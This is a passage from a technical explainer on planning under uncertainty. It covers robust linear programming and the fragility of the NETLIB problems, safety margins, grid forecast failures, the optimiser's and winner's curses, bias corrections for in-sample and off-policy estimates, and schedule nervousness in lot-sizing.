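The 2002 survey mistakenly gives the 450 per cent violation for errors of 0.01 per cent. By the formula, errors that small can break constraint 372 by no more than 45 per cent. The original paper, the 2009 book and Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012) all give 0.1 per cent. The violation of 210,000 per cent did come from errors of 0.01 per cent, so it must belong to another constraint of PILOT4, one whose products total at least 21 million times its right-hand side.

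Seven coefficients are unlikely to all be wrong in the most harmful direction, so in the original paper Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also tried 1,000 sets of independent random errors of up to 0.1 per cent. They report that the plan broke the constraint with probability 0.50, and by more than 150 per cent with probability 0.18. The 2002 survey mistakenly changes "more than" to "at most" in the second result, which is a second slip. The products in the table also give a probability of about 0.18 for a violation above 150 per cent, which confirms the original wording. They also match the original paper's mean violation of 125 per cent, if that mean covers only the cases in which the constraint failed.

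### What protection cost

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski then calculated new plans with enough slack to remain feasible under such errors. Protecting a plan against errors of 0.1 per cent, ten times the size used in the test, never worsened the objective by more than 1 per cent. For these problems, the original plans were only slightly better than the protected ones, and that advantage depended on every coefficient being exact.

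Larger errors cost more to guard against. If every nutrient content in the diet problem could be overstated by 0.1 per cent, the buyer would need about 0.1 per cent more of each grain, which would add a tenth of a cent to the cost. Guarding against a 5 per cent shortfall raises the cost by about 5 per cent, from $1.30 to $1.37.

In some problems, protecting a solution against even small errors makes its calculated performance much worse. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed an antenna of 40 concentric rings, choosing a weight for each ring to minimise the signal sent in unwanted directions while keeping the signal in the intended directions between 0.9 and 1. The optimal design had a calculated unwanted signal of at most 0.018. When the weights were off by random amounts of up to 0.1 per cent, that signal reached between 97 and 536 in 100 trials, and the design broke its constraint by as much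 as 1,338. A design protected against these errors had an unwanted signal of about 0.065, with or without them. This is more than three times the figure calculated for the optimal design, but nobody could have built an antenna that achieved 0.018.

### How far this applies to forecasts

Errors in technical coefficients affect a constraint differently from errors in a demand forecast. The papers of 2000 and 2002 suggest that PILOT4's untidy coefficients describe technological processes or devices, and only the 2009 book adds "forecasts for future demands" to the list. A demand forecast usually appears alone on the right-hand side of a constraint, where an error of 1 per cent causes a violation of about 1 per cent because there are no large products to magnify it.

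However, demand forecasts are far less accurate than the NETLIB data. In tests on one Monash instance, the best real forecast had an average error of about 10 per cent of the load, roughly a thousand times the 0.01 per cent in the NETLIB study. Some forecasts are also coefficients, such as the crop yields in the farmer problem. And a constraint may depend on a small difference between two large forecasts. Suppose a grid expects a demand of 10,000 MW and runs plants that can supply 10,500 MW, to keep 500 MW in reserve. Demand 1 per cent above the forecast would use up a fifth of that reserve.

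The NETLIB problems may also be unusually fragile. As written, many of them can be left without a feasible plan or a finite optimum by an arbitrarily small change in the data. Preprocessing in a modern solver removes most of these cases, which suggests that much of the fragility comes from how the models were written and not from the activities they describe. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's study left the equalities unchanged, which avoided some of this effect but probably not all of it. The share of 13 in 90 is therefore a poor guide to how often a present-day planning model would fail.

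Percentages of the right-hand side can also exaggerate the harm. The worst shortfall in constraint 372 is 450 per cent of 23.4, but only 0.1 per cent of the 105,000 units on each side of the balance. This shortfall of 105 units would disappear if the operator could raise x₈₈₀ by that amount at the last moment without violating another constraint, but it might stop the process if nothing could change once the plan had started. The NETLIB files do not show which is the case, because a linear program does not record what people could do after finding out that it was wrong.

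### Hard and soft constraints

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, define a hard constraint as one that must hold whatever the data turn out to be within a stated range. A planner may break a soft constraint but incurs a penalty. For the firm that bought capacity before knowing demand, meeting demand was a soft constraint, since each unit of unmet demand cost it 50. The depot's 150 kW limit is soft if the network company charges a fee for exceeding it, and hard if a fuse cuts off the site.

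How much a violation matters depends on whether the constraint is hard or soft. A planner can add a penalty for breaking a soft constraint to the objective, so that a small violation adds only a small penalty. Modellers often write soft constraints as hard ones because it is simpler, which makes the plan look stricter than it is. The solver will then accept any worsening of the objective to avoid a one-unit violation under the forecast, but ignore a 50-unit violation that would occur if the forecast were wrong.

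Recourse, a corrective action taken after the true values are known, can make a hard limit manageable. The delivery firm with one van and 101 parcels can hire a second van if one is available that morning. The grid operator must balance supply and demand, but can call on reserve plants. Both need time to act and spare capacity, which the planner usually has to pay for in advance.

### Safety margins in practice

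The usual protection is a safety margin, which means planning to a stricter limit than the real one. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the example of a railway bridge, where engineers might make the bars 30 to 50 per cent thicker than the calculation requires. Shops hold safety stock for the same reason.

How much a margin helps depends on its size relative to the forecast error. Suppose the forecast error for the depot's other load is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 kW, and the planner keeps some of the 150 kW free.

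| Margin | Chance of breaking one limit | Chance of breaking at least one of ten independent limits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 99.9% |
| 5 kW | 16% | 82% |
| 10 kW | 2.3% | 21% |
| 15 kW | 0.1% | 1.3% |

A margin that looks ample for one limit can be too small for a plan with ten. The 15 kW margin also reduces the power available to the vans from 100 kW to 85, whether or not the forecast is wrong that day. (Stochastic optimisation can set the acceptable probability directly.)

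A safety margin set as a fixed percentage of the right-hand side can be too small for some constraints and unnecessary for others. Raising the right-hand side of constraint 372 by 50 per cent adds about 12 units of slack, but the errors of 0.1 per cent could cause a shortfall of 105. The same percentage increase would be wasted on a constraint with no uncertain data.

### When a power grid takes a forecast as fact

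Forecast errors still push electricity grids past their limits, even though grids have large reserves and can correct their plans quickly. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and any surplus raises the grid's frequency. Australia's market operator, AEMO, aims to keep the frequency between 49.85 and 50.15 hertz in normal conditions, and sets power plants' output with an optimisation program called a dispatch engine.

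On 19 August 2025, a fault at one forecasting company produced forecasts of zero output for many wind and solar plants. WattClarity, an Australian electricity-market site, explains in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* that no cap was in force on these plants, so they kept generating. The dispatch engine did not account for their output, and the surplus drove the grid frequency above its normal band. It stayed there for about 30 minutes, according to WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* (2025).

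AEMO had a margin and increased it during the event. Corbet, in *High level view of some contributing factors to 19 August frequency spike*, found that the requirement for reserves able to lower the frequency rose from the typical 210 MW to 400 MW. Such failures are uncommon. AEMO's report for the quarter, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), lists no other case on the mainland in which the frequency left the band for more than five minutes without an identified event such as the loss of a plant. A technical fault caused the forecast error, so the incident is evidence of what happens when an optimiser uses a bad number, not of how often ordinary forecast errors break limits.

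A more ordinary error occurred in Texas on 26 February 2008, when wind power fell two hours earlier than expected, just before the evening peak, and at 8 MW a minute instead of 5. NERC's *Preparing the Grid for Wind Energy Droughts and Down-Ramps* (2026), a review by the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, notes that a conventional plant also failed and demand was higher than forecast. The Texas operator used its reserves and cut 1,150 MW of demand from customers whose supply it could interrupt. Because the three errors coincided, a margin large enough for any one of them might still have been too small.

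With enough warning, operators can cope with a much larger fall in wind. During one hour in June 2023, wind output across three grid regions, including Texas, fell to 1,681 MW while demand was about 157,000 MW. The highest hourly output that month was almost 52,000 MW. NERC reports that forecasts had shown the lull several days ahead, which left operators time to start plants that need more than eight hours' notice, and no emergency followed.

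Recourse can also run short for reasons unrelated to forecasting. *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (Souder, 2026) describes conditions at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 US states and Washington, D.C. PJM paid customers to cut their use on 15 days in 2025 and 2026, compared with eight days in the previous ten years. During one warm week in October 2026, outages, mostly for planned work, left PJM with 66 per cent of its generating capacity, even after it had returned about 10,000 MW to service. These measures met growing demand and covered for plants under maintenance, so PJM would have had only what remained to cover a forecast error that week.

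## Why the chosen plan tends to disappoint

Suppose the van depot can charge in either of two hours, and electricity will cost 20 cents per kWh in both. The forecast for each hour is equally likely to be 19 or 21 cents, so it is unbiased, and the two errors are independent. The solver picks the hour with the lower forecast, which is 19 cents unless both forecasts are 21. The predicted bill for 100 kWh is therefore $19 three times out of four and $21 otherwise. It averages $19.50, although the actual bill is $20 whichever hour the solver picks.

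This average disappointment of 50 cents comes entirely from choosing. If the depot always charged in hour 1, the promised bill would average $20. Unlike in the farmer's budget, curvature has no effect here, because the bill is linear in the price.

### The proof

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. Ben-Haim sets out their premises and a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019).

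A planner has n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ, where higher is better. A true value is the expected value the planner would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice the planner has only estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each is unbiased, meaning that Vᵢ would average μᵢ over many repetitions of the analysis, whatever the true values are. The planner picks the option with the highest estimate.

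Let s be the selected option and t the truly best one. Then

Vₛ − μₛ ≥ Vₛ − μₜ ≥ Vₜ − μₜ.

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than t, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than s. The right-hand side averages zero, since the estimate for t is unbiased. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so its average is at least zero:

E[Vₛ − μₛ] ≥ 0.

The expected disappointment is zero only if the truly best option always has the highest estimate. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, normal or equal in size, and only the truly best option's estimate has to be unbiased. For costs the signs reverse, so the plan that looks cheapest costs more on average than its estimate.

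### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler simulated three options with independent, normally distributed errors. The true values in the table are equally spaced, and the gap and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
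| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 98% |

These disappointment figures come from a *Correction to* the paper, which Smith and Winkler issued in 2007 after a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed a mistake in the simulation. The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1.0 and zero for a gap of 3.0, which made the problem seem to vanish at a much smaller gap than it does. Ben-Haim's notes, written 12 years later, still use the uncorrected figures.

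The disappointment also grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good, the average disappointment is the expected value of the largest error. For independent normal errors, that is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. A retailer whose profit estimates have a standard error of $10,000 would, on average, overestimate the profit of the best-looking of 100 equally good sites by about $25,000. Considering another 900 sites of the same quality would raise the estimated profit of the chosen site by about $7,000 without raising its actual profit.

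### Plans that share components

Suppose the depot's two price forecasts both depend on the same gas price forecast, so they are either both too high or both too low. The model's predicted bill is $19 half the time and $21 half the time, which averages to the true bill of $20. If instead one forecast is always too high when the other is too low, the predicted bill is $19 every time, and the disappointment doubles to $1.

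In practice, errors often have a common source. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rely on one estimate of the oil in place. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), if all the options share a fraction λ of their error variance, the disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − λ). With λ = 0.75 it halves, so for ten equally good options the disappointment is 0.77 standard deviations instead of 1.54.

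An error shared by all the options cancels out when they are compared only if it affects each one equally. If the value of a large oil platform depends more on the amount of oil than the value of a small one does, overestimating the oil favours the large platform, and the error again influences which plan is chosen.

The plans that a solver compares usually share some components, so their errors are correlated. Suppose a firm can accept or reject each of 20 projects, all of which are really worth nothing, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The solver accepts every project with a positive estimate, which adds an average of about 0.4 per project to the plan's estimated value, or 8 in total. Since the projects are worth nothing, the expected disappointment is also 8. A typical combination contains ten projects and has a standard error of about 3.2. There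 are about a million combinations, and if their errors were independent and of that size, the expected disappointment would be about 15, so the shared components remove roughly half of it. The rest grows in proportion to the number of projects, and with 40 projects it would be about 16.

### A wrong promise and a right choice

Disappointment and regret can move in opposite directions. For two options with true values a distance d apart and independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1,

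expected disappointment = √2 φ(d/√2)

expected regret = d Φ(−d/√2),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. The second formula is the loss from a wrong choice multiplied by its probability.

| Gap d | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, and then no choice can be wrong. *The optimizer's curse*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, likewise distinguishes the "curse", an over-optimistic estimate of value, from a bad decision. A plan that misses its budget is therefore weak evidence that the planner should have chosen a different one.

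Over-optimism leads to bad decisions when some options are better understood than others. Suppose a factory's existing process is known to be worth 100, and ten proposed replacements are each actually worth 95. The estimates for the replacements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate averages about 110, and at least one exceeds 100 in more than 97 per cent of cases, so a factory that trusts the estimates will almost always switch and lose 5.

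### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy evidence. Before looking at the estimates, the planner describes the likely true values with a prior distribution. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with each estimate, and the planner ranks the options by the resulting averages, called posterior means. If the prior and the errors are normal,

posterior mean = m + [v / (v + s²)] (V − m),

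where m and v are the mean and variance of the prior, and s² is the variance of the estimate's error. He, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Post-Experiment Decisions*, use this formula for the results of business experiments. The noisier an estimate is, the further the formula pulls it back towards m.

In this example, the prior has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Option | Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Weight on the estimate | Posterior mean |
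|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 20 | 0.2 | 104 |
| B | 112 | 5 | 0.8 | 109.6 |

Option A has the higher estimate, but B is the better choice because so much of A's lead is probably error. If the estimates were equally precise, shrinkage would lower them both but leave their ranking unchanged.

Shrinkage removes the average disappointment because a posterior mean is the average true value over all the cases that would have produced the same estimates. Choosing the highest one doesn't make it too high, since the planner has already taken into account everything that determined the choice. The depot's forecasts lacked this property. They were right on average for a given price, but whenever the forecast was 19 cents, the price was 20. (The calibrated forecasts discussed earlier do have it, which is why their predicted costs remain accurate after optimisation.)

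The guarantee depends on a correct prior, and Ben-Haim objects that the planner may have no way of knowing the distributions involved. In the example, raising the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 40 would put A ahead of B, with posterior means of 116 and about 112. The ranking changes at a standard deviation of about 23.

Past projects can supply some of the missing information. Suppose a firm's estimates for many comparable projects had a standard deviation of 15, and comparing them with the results shows that the errors had a standard deviation of 11. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the true values had a standard deviation of about √(15² − 11²), or 10. Hierarchical Bayesian models formalise this by estimating the prior from a group of similar options. According to Gelman's blog, Smith and Winkler used such models, as did Gelman in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and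 Hao Lu. These models offer little help with a one-off investment unlike anything the firm has done before.

Ben-Haim's alternative needs no prior, but the planner must instead choose a minimum acceptable value, and that choice can change which option is selected. The planner picks the option that can withstand the largest error, measured in standard deviations, before its value falls below the minimum. With a minimum of 100, A can withstand an error of one standard deviation and B an error of 2.4, so the planner picks B. With a minimum of 110, A can withstand 0.5 standard deviations and B 0.4, so the planner picks A.

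Even a correct posterior mean may be the wrong number to give an optimisation model. He and colleagues consider a retailer that tests self-checkout kiosks in a few shops, then decides whether to install them everywhere and how much stock to hold if it does. Overestimating the kiosks' effect may cost more than underestimating it, or less, so He and colleagues adjust the posterior mean separately for each decision. The adjustment can go up or down, and it shrinks as the experiment grows. In many cases, the adjusted figures performed as well or almost as well as a full Bayesian calculation of the best decision.

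### When somebody else makes the selection

The winner's curse in auctions has much the same mathematics. If several companies bid for an oil lease on the basis of their own unbiased estimates, the winner is usually the one that overestimated the oil the most. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of the evidence, which includes a set of classroom auctions where students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bids averaged $10.01. In other experiments, groups of three or four bidders made some of the profit that theory predicted, but groups of six or seven lost money, as one would expect if the largest error grows with the number of estimates.

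The same review reports that the winning bids in a 1969 sale of Alaskan leases totalled $900 million, against $370 million for the second-highest bids. That gap shows how much the companies disagreed, but not whether the winners lost money. Some bidders may also be habitually more optimistic than others, in which case an auction selects for bias as well as random error.

The optimiser's curse and the winner's curse differ in who holds the estimates. A planner sees the estimates for all the options and can shrink them together, whereas a bidder sees only one estimate and has to allow for winning being a sign of having bid too much.

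House sellers can make the selection too. Suppose a company offers to buy houses at its valuations, which are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by $20,000 on every purchase, even though its valuations are unbiased.

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) connects this problem with the losses of Zillow, an American property company that stopped buying houses in November 2021. Such companies normally attract owners who will accept a lower price for a quick sale. By June 2021, however, the typical listed house had a buyer within 30 days in about 67 per cent of US metropolitan areas, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. Owners had less reason to accept a lower price for speed, so a larger share of those still selling to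 Zillow had houses it had overvalued. Zillow kept expanding, while its competitors appear to have cut back.

Buchak and colleagues base this explanation on a model fitted to earlier data, and decline to speculate about why Zillow expanded. In a business-school case, *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) also treat selection by sellers as only one possible reason for losses of roughly $500 million. Zillow's chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, according to Fortune (2021). Both causes may have contributed, since larger forecast errors give sellers more to exploit.

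### Plans fitted to past data

Many planners skip the separate forecast and choose the plan that would have cost least, on average, over a set of past observations. That average, the plan's in-sample cost, is usually lower than its future cost. As in the proof above, this is because the chosen plan costs no more on the past data than the truly best plan, whose in-sample cost is an unbiased estimate of its future cost.

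Suppose a planner sets a stock level, and the cost is the square of the difference between stock and demand. Demand has a variance of 400, and the planner has ten past observations. Stocking their mean gives the lowest in-sample cost, which averages 360. The average future cost is 440, of which 400 comes from variation in demand and 40 from error in the estimated mean. The disappointment is 80 (440 − 360) and the regret is 40 (440 − 400). With n observations they are 800/n and 400/n, so ten times as much data would cut both by 90%.

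In *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023) derive a correction for this bias. It combines how far each observation moved the plan with how much that move changed the cost measured on the same observation. In the stock example, the correction is twice the in-sample cost divided by n. It averages 72, which raises the estimate from 360 to 432 and removes nine-tenths of the bias. The method generalises Akaike's information criterion, which offsets the advantage a model gains from having more adjustable parameters.

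The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside some of the data, chooses a plan using the rest and tests it on the part set aside. This takes more computation, and it can be too pessimistic because each plan uses less data than the final one will. Iyengar and colleagues compared the methods on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations. The in-sample figure understated the objective, and five-fold cross-validation overstated it. The new criterion was accurate enough to identify the best level of caution for the portfolio. They also show that constraints reduce the bias, which fits the finding that a ban on short selling protected investors from estimation error.

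The criterion relies on the curvature of the objective, so it doesn't apply directly to a linear one. *Debiasing In-Sample Policy Performance for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization* (Gupta, Huang and Rusmevichientong, 2021) provides a correction for linear objectives. Its example has 100 projects, of which 14 are worth 1 each and 86 are worth −1 each. The planner has three noisy observations of each project and accepts the projects whose observations have a positive average.

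| Method | Estimated value of the accepted projects |
|---|---|
| In-sample value | 18.36 |
| Cross-validation, leaving out one observation at a time | −1.86 |
| Correction by Gupta and colleagues | 2.95 |
| True value | 2.97 |

The in-sample value is more than six times the true value, and higher even than the 14 that a planner with perfect information could earn. The cross-validation estimate is negative, which suggests that the firm would do better to accept no projects. That estimate is very close to −1.87, the true value of the choices a planner would make with only two observations per project, but this planner has three. The correction avoids this problem by using all three observations, and it uses the optimisation model to estimate how much the noise inflates the promised value.

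### When fresh data does not remove the optimism

Testing a plan on fresh data is a useful safeguard if the data show what the plan would have achieved, but often they can't. A hospital's records, for example, show how each patient fared on the treatment given, but not how they would have fared on the alternatives, so analysts use a statistical model to estimate the missing outcomes.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported a gain. In 53 of them, the gain depended on modelled outcomes, and in 35 the same fitted model was used both to choose the decision and to evaluate it. Of the 53 papers, 25 cited the model's accuracy to defend their results, and 4 fitted a second model to separate data.

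A second model removes the effect of random noise, but not the effect of errors shared by both models. Suppose the benefit of a drug rises steadily from 0 to 100 as the dose increases to 99 per cent of the maximum, then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data from a trial with random doses, and fits a straight line through the origin. The line's root mean squared error is only about 6, but it leads the analyst to choose the maximum dose, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the actual benefit is zero. Another analyst with fresh data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction. The example, apart from its numbers, comes from Bastani and colleagues, who accept that so sudden a drop is unlikely in practice. They argue that models with many variables leave more room for such errors, especially for rare kinds of people or treatments.

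They also tested an algorithm, proposed in a 2018 paper, that assigns refugees to American towns and cities to raise employment. Two earlier papers had estimated gains of 22 to 75 per cent from this kind of matching. In the simulation, they trained the algorithm on 33,000 invented refugees and used it to assign 1,000 others to 43 locations with limited capacity. Some refugees were more employable than others and some locations had more jobs, but no refugee was especially suited to any location, so no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The 2018 paper's evaluation method still produced an estimated gain of about 60 per cent.

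This result shows that the original evaluation was unreliable, because it could report a large gain where none existed, but not that the real algorithm fails. A more trustworthy test, inverse probability weighting, uses only the refugees who went where the algorithm would have sent them, and gives more weight to those whose placement was unlikely. It needs no model of the missing outcomes, but with 43 locations few refugees qualify, so its estimates are noisy. The algorithm's developers have since applied it and related methods to American data. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of consistent size across all the methods, statistically significant in most cases.

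Partial fixes can make the optimism worse. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies programmes that can treat only a fixed number of people. It finds that refitting only the outcome model on separate data, while keeping the selection made on the original data, inflated the estimated benefit further. The original model had partly fitted the lucky results of the people selected, and the new one had not.

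Planners can also take the later test into account when they choose the plan. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) derives the trade-off between a plan's expected gain and the chance that a test on held-out data will confirm it. The plan most likely to pass stays close to current practice, because the existing data then contain many people who received what the plan recommends. Raising the expected gain above that plan's level lowers the chance of confirmation.

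## Schedules that change with every new forecast

Firms usually solve a planning model again every week or every hour as new forecasts arrive, and each new plan may contradict the last. The van depot, for example, moved its whole charging session to save 10 cents after a small change in two price forecasts. A factory that replans every week can face such changes all year, and its suppliers and staff may already have acted on the old plan. Production planners call this problem "nervousness".

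### Planning on a rolling horizon

In rolling-horizon planning, the planner forecasts demand over a window with a fixed number of periods and solves the model for the whole window. *Production lot sizing for deterministic rolling schedules* (1986) explains that the planner carries out only the earliest decision before solving the model again. By then the window has moved forward one period, which adds a new forecast at its end, and the older forecasts may have changed.

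The later decisions in each plan are provisional, but other people rely on them. Many factories use material requirements planning (MRP), which works backwards from the schedule for finished products to determine orders for their parts. When a product's schedule changes, the orders for all its parts may change too. Kazan, Nagi and Rump (2000), in *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules*, count adding a production run, cancelling one, or changing its quantity as nervousness.

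### A demand of 39 or 41

A shop pays 100 for each delivery, whatever its size, and 1 for each unit it keeps from one period to the next. It starts with no stock, and deliveries arrive immediately. The forecast demand for the next three periods is 50, 60 and 39 units. Ordering all 149 units now costs 238: 100 for the delivery, 60 to hold the second period's units for one period, and 78 to hold the third period's units for two. Then the forecast for the third period rises from 39 to 41.

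| Plan | Cost if the third demand is 39 | Cost if the third demand is 41 |
|---|---|---|
| One order now | 238 | 242 |
| Orders in periods 1 and 2 | 239 | 241 |
| Orders in periods 1 and 3 | 260 | 260 |
| An order every period | 300 | 300 |

The best plan is now to order 50 units today and 101 next period. Today's order has fallen by two thirds to save 1.

Wagner and Whitin published an exact method for this problem in 1958. It relies on the fact that, in at least one cheapest plan, every order covers the demand of a whole number of periods. An order that covered only part of a later period's demand would add holding costs without saving a delivery. If C(t) is the lowest cost of meeting demand from period t onwards, then

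C(t) = minimum over j ≥ t of [100 + cost of holding the units for periods t + 1 to j + C(j + 1)],

and the cost after the last period is zero. The method works backwards. With a third demand of 39, C(3) is 100, C(2) is 139 and C(1) is 238. With 41, they are 100, 141 and 241.

Each order covers whole periods, so its size cannot change by just a unit or two when the best plan changes. The two cheapest plans cost the same when demand in the third period is 40, and the order size jumps at that point, just as the solution of a linear program jumps from one corner of the feasible region to another.

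The jump barely changes the shop's own costs. If it orders 50 units today and learns next period that the third demand will be 39 after all, it pays 239 instead of 238. But a supplier that had prepared 149 units now has 99 left over, and the shop's model doesn't include that cost.

Exact forecasts don't prevent such changes either. Suppose demand in the third period really is 41 and the shop has ordered 50 units. Next period, the window reaches the fourth period, whose demand is 45. The shop should now order 146 units instead of the planned 101, because holding the extra 45 units for two periods costs 90 and saves a delivery that costs 100.

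When a product has many parts, a schedule change like this can make the plan infeasible. Dellaert and Jeunet (2003) give an example in *Demand forecast accuracy and performance of inventory policies under multi-level rolling schedule*. The planner knows demand exactly for four periods at a time. When the window moves forward, the best order for one part grows from 102 units to 210. The new schedule requires 249 units of another component, but only 221 are available, and it is too late to order more.

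### Exact optimisation against simple rules

Planners had simpler rules for choosing order sizes long before they had computers. The economic order quantity (EOQ) balances delivery and holding costs for steady demand:

EOQ = √(2 × cost of a delivery × average demand / holding cost).

For the shop, this is 99.7 units before the revision and 100.3 after it, so today's order hardly changes. The drawback is that the shop has about 50 units left after the first period, too few for the 60 it needs, so it must pay for another delivery while it still has stock.

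Some simple rules are less steady. The Silver-Meal rule, from 1973, extends an order to cover another period as long as this lowers the average cost per period. When demand in the third period rises above 40 units, the order falls from 149 units to 110.

With exact forecasts over a long window, the Wagner-Whitin method should beat these rules. *Cost increases to demand uncertainty in MRP lot sizing* (de Bodt and van Wassenhove, 1983) tested what happens when the forecasts contain errors. *Incorporating demand uncertainty and forecast error in supply chain planning models* (Fildes and Kingsman, 2011) describes the experiment. Demand averaged 200 units, with a standard deviation of up to 50. Any uncertainty raised costs by about 10 per cent, and the choice of rule then made little difference.

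Fildes and Kingsman criticise the simulation's design. Demand varied randomly around a constant level, but the simulated planner forecast it with exponential smoothing, which gives extra weight to recent sales and so reacts to noise. Some of the added cost therefore came from an unsuitable forecasting method. The factory could also meet current demand immediately, so it never ran out of stock.

In 1984 Wemmerlöv and Whybark compared 14 rules more evenly by giving each one enough safety stock to meet nearly all demand. According to Fildes and Kingsman, Wemmerlöv's research supported the view that results for known demand do not carry over to uncertain demand. *The behaviour of lot-sizing procedures in the presence of forecast errors* (1989), which also covers 14 rules, found that forecast errors caused shortages and larger inventories at the same time, because stock arrived for demand that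 did not appear and was missing where demand was higher than forecast. Adding safety stock raised inventories further and led to more orders.

Fildes and Kingsman simulated a two-stage factory over 20,000 periods, comparing six rules at equal levels of service. With perfect foresight, the Wagner-Whitin method was the cheapest and the EOQ the most expensive. When demand varied randomly and the factory had to forecast it, the EOQ was always the cheapest and Wagner-Whitin almost always the most expensive, although the rules other than the EOQ differed little. A likely reason is that Wagner-Whitin times each delivery for when stock should run out, whereas the EOQ's leftover stock also protects against forecast errors.

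Dellaert and Jeunet tested products with ten parts and forecast errors of up to 60 per cent of average demand. They applied the Wagner-Whitin method to one part at a time, so it did not guarantee the cheapest plan for the whole product. Its plans cost about 7 per cent more than those of the best simple rule when forecasts had no errors, and about 2 per cent more at every error level they tried. The EOQ's plans cost 35 per cent more than the best rule's without errors, but the same once errors reached 50 per cent. Contrary to the 1983 result, the rules' costs still differed under uncertainty, but the exact method had no advantage.

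In the same experiment, reducing the forecast error from 10 per cent to zero cut the Wagner-Whitin method's cost by half, while reducing it from 60 per cent to 10 per cent cut the cost by only a tenth. The simulation increased safety stocks until no shortages occurred, which probably explains much of this difference. A small error would cost less for a firm that tolerates occasional shortages.

*Lot sizing for varying degrees of demand uncertainty* compares cases in which different shares of demand come from advance orders. When uncertainty was low, solving the model exactly on a rolling horizon gave the best order sizes, but as uncertainty increased, a reorder-point policy did better. This suggests using exact optimisation when customers order well in advance. Lee and Adam found that larger forecast errors made it harder to tell which rule was better.

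A more accurate forecast may not make a schedule much more stable, either. *Correlating MRP system nervousness with forecast errors* (1998) reports a simulation in which larger errors did not necessarily make schedules less stable, and a suitable rule reduced the instability. The shop's example shows how this can happen, since a change of two units is enough to overturn the Wagner-Whitin plan if demand is near 40 but leaves an EOQ order almost unchanged.

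### Charging for changes or ruling them out

In *Less Nervous MRP Systems* (1979), Carlson, Jucker and Kropp note that planners often gave the exact method's "extreme sensitivity" to forecasts as a reason for not using it. They propose adding the cost of changing the current schedule to the objective, so that the plan changes only when the saving exceeds that cost.

Suppose the shop adds a charge of 5 for any delivery that was not in the previous plan. If the third period's demand is d, splitting the order saves d − 40, so the shop now splits it only if d is above 45. When d is 41, it orders 151 units today and pays 1 more than the minimum. If the charge for a change is K, the chosen plan costs at most K more than the cheapest plan under the new forecast, as long as the old plan is still feasible. If it cost more than that, the shop would do better to pay the charge and switch.

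Freezing the schedule has no such limit. Planners may not change anything for a set number of periods. If the shop froze today's order at 149 units and the third demand was 41, it would be two units short and would need safety stock or another delivery. A milder version fixes only the delivery dates and leaves each quantity open until its date arrives. *The stochastic dynamic production/inventory lot-sizing problem with service-level constraints* (2004) studies this approach, which Bookbinder and Tan had proposed. The table compares fixing the dates with the charge of 5, both for a minor revision and for real news that demand will more than double. The costs shown exclude that charge.

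| Rule | Third demand revised to 41 | Third demand revised to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Replan freely | 241 | 260 |
| Charge 5 for a new delivery | 242 | 260 |
| Fix the delivery dates | 242 | 340 |

Both restrictions prevent the jump at 41. At 90, the best plan adds a delivery in period 3. The charge is too small to prevent this, but the shop with fixed dates cannot add the delivery and pays 80 more. However, a supplier can rely completely on fixed dates, whereas a charge only makes changes less frequent.

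Kazan and colleagues tested broader charges, for added, cancelled and altered production runs, in simulations of 1,040 periods. If starting a run cost 40, adding one at the last minute cost another 20 and cancelling one cost 10; changes to later periods cost less. The ordinary Wagner-Whitin method usually had the lowest production and holding costs, but it had the highest total cost once the charges for changes were included. When every forecast in the window could change, a version of the method that allowed for the charges did best in most cases.

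Even so, when a run cost 40, every method cost over 70 per cent more than the lowest cost possible with perfect information. This gap depends on the charges, which Kazan and colleagues assumed rather than measured in a factory. A planner who sets the charge too high will stick to outdated plans, while setting it too low will repeatedly disturb suppliers.

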